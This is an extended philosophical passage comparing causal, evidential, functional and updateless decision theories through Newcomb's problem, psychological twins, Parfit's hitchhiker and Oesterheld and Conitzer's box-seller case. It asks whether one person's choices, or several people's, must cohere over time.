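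Stern's remedy is to require also that a genuine chooser be certain how likely she is to choose each option. For cases in which she already knows something about the outcome, Stern considers the stronger condition that every option be equally likely. Stern says this may be too strict, because people come to decisions with habits and an upbringing. It also fits badly with Newcomb's predictor. If each option has a 50% chance until the moment of choice, nobody could have predicted the choice the day before with better than even odds, so a 99% record must come almost entirely from people who weren't making genuine choices. Stern doesn't insist on any of these conditions, and would be content if readers who find them too demanding took this as a new argument against CDT.

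### The twins

In Newcomb's problem, the chooser's act tends to match a predictor's guess, but it could instead match another person's act. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent and her psychological twin in separate rooms, unable to communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, knowing that the other reasons exactly as she does. Cooperating gives the other twin $1,000,000, and defecting gives oneself $1,000. So they get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

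David Lewis showed in 1979 that this has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. A follower of CDT defects, since she can't affect what her twin does and gets the $1,000 whatever her twin chooses. Her twin reasons the same way, so they leave with $1,000 each. A follower of EDT cooperates, because her cooperating would be evidence that her twin will too.

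Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends cooperating, but its follower chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 though neither affects the other. When one twin considers defecting, she supposes that their shared procedure outputs "defect", so both defect and she gets $1,000. When she considers cooperating, she supposes that both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) had already proposed a similar theory, which represents the decision-maker as a computation.

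In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the chooser plays the part of the second calculator, so a follower of FDT takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, she smokes, because the lesion is linked to her choice but doesn't compute it. Similarly, two calculators may both happen to be pink, but they don't compute their color, and buying a green one instead of one of them would not have changed the other.

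So she needs to know how a predictor works as well as how often it is right. She should take one box if the predictor thinks through her decision, but both if it just looks for a gene that one-boxers tend to carry, since that case resembles the lesion. This is true even if the two methods are equally accurate.

### Supposing the impossible

A deterministic procedure that outputs "defect" on a given input does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336. But to compare her options, a follower of FDT has to suppose first that the procedure outputs "defect" on that input and then that it outputs "cooperate". At least one of these suppositions is logically impossible, as Easwaran also points out in a note on Yudkowsky's theory.

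Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may turn out to be a contradiction. This comparison helps somewhat, but the mathematicians don't yet know the answer, whereas a follower of FDT may be almost certain of what her procedure will output and still have to suppose otherwise. She also needs to know what else would change along with the output. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working this out, and call it perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. CDT has an advantage here, because there are established ways of learning about causes from observation and experiment.

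Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by arguing that its followers get more of what they want. FDT's followers take one box and get rich. They smoke in the smoking lesion problem and enjoy it, and they stay in Damascus and save the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim that FDT does best to "fair" problems, since someone could always pay people for following a rival theory. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in that problem. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely.

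In one of their examples, a blackmailer can foresee whether a victim would pay $1,000 to stop a leak that would cost her $1,000,000. The blackmailer sets the leak in motion only if she expects the victim to pay. Followers of EDT and CDT would pay, so they get blackmailed. A follower of FDT would refuse even after receiving the letter, so the blackmailer leaves her alone.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, published objections on his blog in 2018. He thinks that someone who has already received such a letter should obviously pay. Even if people who refuse rarely get letters, she has one and can no longer avoid being blackmailed. Schwarz also imagines a man deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably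 not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT he should have children, even though he already knows that he exists.

A man in the same position who followed CDT would have a happier life. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a family of CDT followers would probably not have produced him. As with the boxes, the two sides disagree about whom to compare, so the record of FDT's followers can't settle the matter by itself.

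### Do the twins have to cohere?

Easwaran and Stern don't discuss the twins. Their two conditions, a shared aim and the ability to coordinate, are about when credences should fit together, so applying them to the twins' choices extends the argument beyond what they claim.

The twins meet neither condition. Each wants only her own money, so they have no common aim, like Paul and Nancy, the congressional opponents. They are also kept apart, like Paul and the billionaire Sheldon. The conditions therefore give them no reason to act as a unit, even though they leave with $2,000 between them when they could have had $2,000,000. A follower of FDT would still cooperate, but she would do so for her own sake and would reason the same way about a twin she hated.

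The twins lack the causal connections Easwaran and Stern have in mind, through which people share information and adjust to one another. One might object that the twins coordinate better than any married couple, since their acts always match. But even if we counted their likeness as a connection, they would still lack a shared aim.

The twins' beliefs are not at fault either. The bookie could win money from Christensen and his wife because their credences differed, but the twins can agree about everything and still each end up $999,000 poorer than if they had both cooperated.

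Suppose the twins could talk beforehand but still cared only about themselves. Each might promise to cooperate. Unless breaking the promise would itself make a twin worse off, CDT would still recommend defecting, and the conditions would still require nothing of them.

Now suppose the twins can't talk, but have a joint account and care only about its balance. Cooperating adds $1,000,000 to the account and defecting adds $1,000, whatever the other twin does. CDT now favors cooperating by $999,000. EDT and FDT also favor cooperating, and there is no longer a dilemma.

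The shared aim is enough here because neither twin needs to know what the other will do. It would not be enough if the bank paid into the account only when exactly one of them cooperated. Two people who reason exactly alike would then fail every time, unless each tossed a coin, which would work only half the time. If they had no way of talking, this would be bad luck. If they had a telephone, they could agree on which of them would cooperate, and if they didn't bother to call, they would be making the same kind of mistake as the couple who came home with strawberries and a roast.

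## Before and after the prediction: must one person's choices agree over time?

A follower of CDT who hears about Newcomb's problem the day before the predictor acts can still influence the prediction. Suppose she can buy a lock that will stop her from taking the $1,000 tomorrow. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and can take the lock into account, she can expect $990,000 with it. Without it, she knows she will take both boxes, so she can expect $11,000. CDT therefore recommends paying up to $979,000 for the lock. This is an example of binding, in which an earlier self fixes what a later self will do.

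If nobody sells her a lock, she takes both boxes the next day. The twins with a joint account had no dilemma once they both wanted the same money. Her earlier and later selves also want the same money, but they still favor different choices because only the later self treats the prediction as already fixed.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, note that most decision theorists don't hold this against CDT. Binding herself affects the box only if she does it before the prediction, so it makes sense for her to value it only then.

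### The hitchhiker who is already safe

EDT avoids this split in the standard problem, because on the day of the choice, taking one box is still evidence that the opaque box contains the money. EDT no longer avoids the split if the chooser already knows what the box contains.

The best-known example comes from Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker without cash will die in the desert unless a passing driver takes her to the city. The driver is selfish and reads intentions very well, and he will take her only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 when they arrive. Once they are there, he can't make her pay. If her rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her and the driver is right 99% of the time, her prospects in the desert are:

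- If she would pay: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010
- If she would refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

In the desert, both CDT and EDT recommend that she bind herself to pay, if she can. In the city, both recommend keeping the $1,000. Under EDT, paying would have been strong evidence that the driver would stop, but she already knows that he did. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Can you control the past?* that followers of either theory therefore rarely reach the city.

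Carlsmith finds another case more damaging to EDT. Termites would do $1,000,000 of damage to a woman's house, and she doesn't know whether she has them. An accurate and honest predictor finds out, and sends her a letter if she has termites or will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, but not both. Once she has the letter, EDT recommends paying, because recipients who pay almost never have termites. Before any letter came, she would have wanted to bind herself not to pay, because paying does nothing for the house and being someone who pays only brings more letters.

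In such conflicts, followers of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai and others developed, act on the policy that looked best before they observed anything. "Pay if rescued" was a better policy than "refuse if rescued", so a follower of UDT pays the driver without needing a lock or contract to make her do it. She also ignores the letter about the termites.

The drawback is that she sometimes acts against what she now knows to be best. In the city she gives away $1,000 and gets nothing for it. This violates a principle William MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain what each option would bring should take the best one.

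UDT's recommendation is harder to accept in another of Carlsmith's examples. A very good predictor, who doesn't yet know whether some distant digit of pi is even or odd, promises to give a woman $1,000,000 if it is even, provided that she would have given him $1,000 had it been odd. The digit turns out to be odd, and he asks for the $1,000. To someone who thought odd and even equally likely, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. So UDT recommends paying, although she now knows that the digit is odd and could never have been even.

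Carlsmith would be happy to pay the driver, and suspects that much of the dispute is over the word "rational", since everyone agrees that it is good to be a person who pays. The greater worry is which earlier point of view should count. There may never have been a time when the woman knew about the promise but not about the digit. If she goes back far enough, she reaches a childhood self whose judgment she has good reason not to trust. Nobody can apply UDT without first choosing an earlier point of view, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

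Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a version of CDT that evaluates policies and ignores observations made at certain times. Barnett argues that this is a virtue in someone who has to give assurances that other people can rely on. The hitchhiker has to give such an assurance. But she benefits from being reliable while she is in the desert, and the critics of UDT never denied this.

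### Paying to avoid one's own choice

In all these cases, a defender of CDT can say that the losers had worse opportunities. Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a case in which a follower of CDT gives money away when he could have left without losing anything.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3. It is worth 75 cents on average, so he can expect to lose 25 cents, and EDT recommends buying nothing.

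A follower of CDT reasons that the money is already in place. The seller expected him to buy at most one box, so at least one of them is full. His credences that each box is full must then add up to at least 100%, so at least one of those credences is 50% or higher. He values that box at $1.50 or more, so he buys it for $1. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

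Now suppose the seller made her prediction on Sunday and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday. He knows he will buy one and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so CDT recommends paying the 20 cents. He then loses 20 cents for certain, when he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

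Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a Dutch book. Some philosophers would object that a bookie mustn't know more than the bettor, but someone else could make the prediction and fill the boxes, so the seller needn't know what's inside. The case still differs from the Mars rover case, where the bookie could win because the woman's credence in a landing moved to the wrong number after the launch. Here the buyer's credences needn't change at all. On Monday he treats Tuesday's purchase as an event to predict, but on Tuesday he treats it as an act and judges it only by its effects.

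The buyer's loss is also harder to explain away than the two-boxer's, because he would have been 20 cents richer if he had refused both offers, while a two-boxer can deny that taking one box would have made her richer.

One reply is that the buyer should toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller can't predict the coin, the buyer will pick a full box at least half the time and make 50 cents or more on average. But CDT never rates tossing the coin above buying the box that looks better. Also, a seller who can see the buyer toss the coin could then empty both boxes.

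Another causalist reply is that he makes no mistake on either day. On Monday he is right to expect that he will buy a box, and 20 cents is a fair price for preventing it. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that someone who followed EDT on Monday, and expected to follow CDT on Tuesday, would pay too. On Tuesday he chooses the act with the best expected effects. Different points of view are appropriate on the two days, as they are before and after the prediction in Newcomb's problem.

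This comparison is weak because the seller made her prediction before either day. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser loses her influence over the box at a definite moment. With transparent boxes, a similar change occurs for a follower of EDT when she sees what is inside. No such change occurs between Monday and Tuesday. The causalist can still say that each decision was correct when he made it, but he can't say that new circumstances explain why the decisions conflict.

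Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider changing CDT so that on Tuesday the buyer follows the plan he would have committed himself to on Monday. He would then refuse to pay the 20 cents. But suppose his wife gets Monday's offer instead. They share a bank account, have the same beliefs and both follow CDT. She pays 20 cents to keep him away from the boxes, and it is unclear how a rule about keeping to one's own plans could stop her. The couple lose money without disagreeing, unlike Christensen and his wife, who lost money to a bookie because they disagreed about the rain.

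### Is the inability to bind oneself an excuse?

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, think that a rational person can make a disastrous series of choices without making a mistake. In their example, Satan offers Eve half an apple, then half of what remains, and so on, offering her infinitely many pieces within two minutes. She may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives each piece a value equal to its size and expulsion a value of −10.

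If Eve's decision about one piece doesn't affect her decisions about the others, she does better to take it, whatever else she takes. So she takes them all and ends up at 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have refused them all and stayed at 0. If she could bind herself, she might take only the first million pieces. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational. They don't accept that a sequence of choices can be irrational if every choice in it is rational.

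To make this easier to believe, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles. Each adviser decides about one piece and cares only about Eve. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37. The others reason the same way, so Eve takes every piece and loses Eden.

Meacham turns their defense into a general principle, that a theory isn't at fault for an odd result if the result arises only for people who can't bind themselves. He then shows that this has an awkward consequence for Arntzenius and colleagues, who are themselves causal decision theorists. Causal theorists often answer "why ain'cha rich?" by pointing to cases in which followers of EDT end up poor. In one, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox:

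| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. A follower of CDT ignores the prediction, backs the Yankees and makes $7 on average over the series. A follower of EDT would rather win $2 than $1 and would rather lose $1 than $2, so she backs the Red Sox every time and loses $7 on average.

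Carlsmith doubts that her reasoning could settle on a team. If she hears that she will lose and decides to back the Red Sox, she can infer that the Yankees will win, and should then back them instead. But even if the example works, she would have bound herself to backing the Yankees before hearing from the predictor, so by the principle about binding, her losses don't count against EDT. The principle does less to defend CDT, because the predictor in Newcomb's problem might have acted before the chooser was born. A chooser who follows CDT would then take both boxes no matter how well she could bind herself.

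Meacham rejects the principle, comparing it to an older and equally doubtful one about leaving choices to chance. The principle would also do little for the man with the two boxes. If he could bind himself on Monday, he would no longer pay the 20 cents. But because the seller made her prediction on Sunday, CDT would recommend that he bind himself to buy a box, and he could expect to lose 25 cents.

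In *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, Fullhart (2023) defends theories like this on other grounds. A theory is self-defeating if people who follow it can get worse results, by the theory's own standard, than they could have had. Fullhart argues that such a theory can still be consistent, guide action and provide a basis for criticizing people, so self-defeat alone is no reason to reject it.

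One example is a Russian nobleman who is left-wing at 20 and knows that he will be right-wing at 60. At 20 he can sign away $50,000 of a future inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. At both ages he would rather give nothing than give to both sides, since the gifts would cancel out. But if he acts on his current preferences each time, he gives to both.

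The nobleman is easy to excuse because his two selves want different things. The buyer wants the same thing on Monday and Tuesday, so he needs a different excuse. Fullhart's claim is meant to cover both, but it shows only that the 20 cents can't refute CDT without further argument. Oesterheld and Conitzer can also rely on Tuesday's sale alone, in which the buyer makes one decision and expects to regret it.

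### What an intention can do

DiGiovanni builds on Hedden's view that a person's time slices are like different people, and argues that nobody has a duty to make their choices consistent over time. On this view, the later self is choosing what to do now, not a sequence or a policy. If the sequence turns out badly, that results from the decisions of two agents, neither of whom controlled all of it.

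With transparent boxes, for instance, the earlier self may fully intend to take only one. DiGiovanni thinks this intention doesn't oblige the later self to do it, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. The later self wants the million, but she can already see whether it is there, and leaving the $1,000 behind won't make it any more likely to be.

Carlsmith asks why a hitchhiker who would gladly wear a bomb that went off if she didn't pay shouldn't just pay without it. DiGiovanni imagines that the hitchhiker's mother, who values her daughter's life as much as her daughter does, meets her and the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that the mother burn $5. To DiGiovanni, Carlsmith's question is like asking why the mother doesn't just burn the money.

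The comparison assumes that a person's own plan binds her no more than a demand made to somebody else. Bratman (2017) disagrees, and holds that plans organize action both within one life and among several people. They settle questions in advance and guide what we do later. DiGiovanni answers that people ordinarily carry out their plans because they learn nothing relevant between making them and acting on them. This answer works well for the hitchhiker, who learns that she is safe. It works less well for the man with the boxes, who learns nothing between Monday and Tuesday and would still abandon a plan to buy neither.

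Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, use consistency over time to argue for taking one box. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through even though the ball has already gone. A rational person's beliefs, desires and intentions fit together over time, and her choice is part of that longer process. They conclude that her choice and the predictor's expectation have a common cause, and that the standard argument for taking both boxes is mistaken.

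A two-boxer could accept nearly all of this. She agrees that her character led to both the prediction and the choice, and denies only that this gives her a reason to leave $1,000 behind. Someone who has meant to take both boxes all her life also follows through on her earlier intentions when she takes them. So matching one's choice to one's earlier states favors one-boxing only for a person who had already settled on it.

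### Can the two selves coordinate?

It again goes beyond Easwaran and Stern's claims to apply their two conditions, a shared aim and the ability to coordinate, to choices made before and after a prediction.

The chooser in Newcomb's problem meets the first condition because she wants the same money on both days. The man with the boxes also meets it. The hitchhiker meets it if she cares about her life as a whole, not only about how much money she has on arrival.

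It is less clear whether they can coordinate. Easwaran and Stern count memory and intention among the ways a person's time slices communicate. The chooser can decide today to take one box, and tomorrow she will remember deciding it. Her later self can't reply, but the couple in the shop could also have coordinated with a single message. Nothing will force her to take the second box. If coordinating requires only that she can make a plan, remember it and physically carry it out, then she can coordinate without being bound to the plan.

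It may require more than that. Once the couple have agreed on a picnic, neither has any reason to buy a roast, so the agreement needs no enforcement. The chooser's plan is different, because under CDT she gains $1,000 by breaking it. The advisers in their cubicles have the same problem. Even if they all met for lunch first and agreed to accept only the first million pieces, the next adviser in line would still see that one more piece could only do Eve good. They could not rely on one another, however much they talked.

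We can't tell from Easwaran and Stern's examples whether coordination requires this kind of reliance, because the people in them who can talk have no reason to break their agreements. Bermúdez reports Johanna Thoma's related worry about people who stick to a plan after their preferences have changed. Their time slices must be united enough to care about one another's resolutions, but separate enough that the present slice's preferences don't simply determine the choice.

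Binding oneself to the plan would make it reliable, but perhaps only by removing the later choice. In a 2025 exchange under Carlsmith's essay, Jan Betley asked whether a hitchhiker who had really committed herself would have anything left to decide in the city. Carlsmith replied that people often think of keeping a promise as still a choice. If the hitchhiker has no choice left, her later self isn't coordinating with anyone, but if she does have one, she needs a reason to pay, and she has none under CDT or EDT.

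On the more demanding reading, a follower of CDT can't coordinate with her earlier self about the boxes, while someone who keeps her plans can. The follower of CDT would therefore be excused from the demand because her own theory makes her unable to meet it. That is too generous, for the same reason that a couple should still have to agree on dinner when the husband refuses to discuss it.

The less demanding reading avoids this, but its verdict depends on which time slices we include. If the collective includes the chooser before the prediction, then even by CDT's standards it could have had an expected $990,000 by planning to take one box and sticking to the plan. If the predictor acted before she was born, none of her time slices could have affected the box's contents, so by CDT's standards they do best together by taking both boxes.

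The husband and wife with the shared account are a simpler case, because no million is at stake. They want the same thing, believe the same things and can talk on Monday evening, and they need only keep their money. Suppose she pays the 20 cents anyway, because she knows that by Tuesday he will think one of the boxes worth buying whatever she says. Then only his way of choosing prevents them from following a plan that would have cost nothing.
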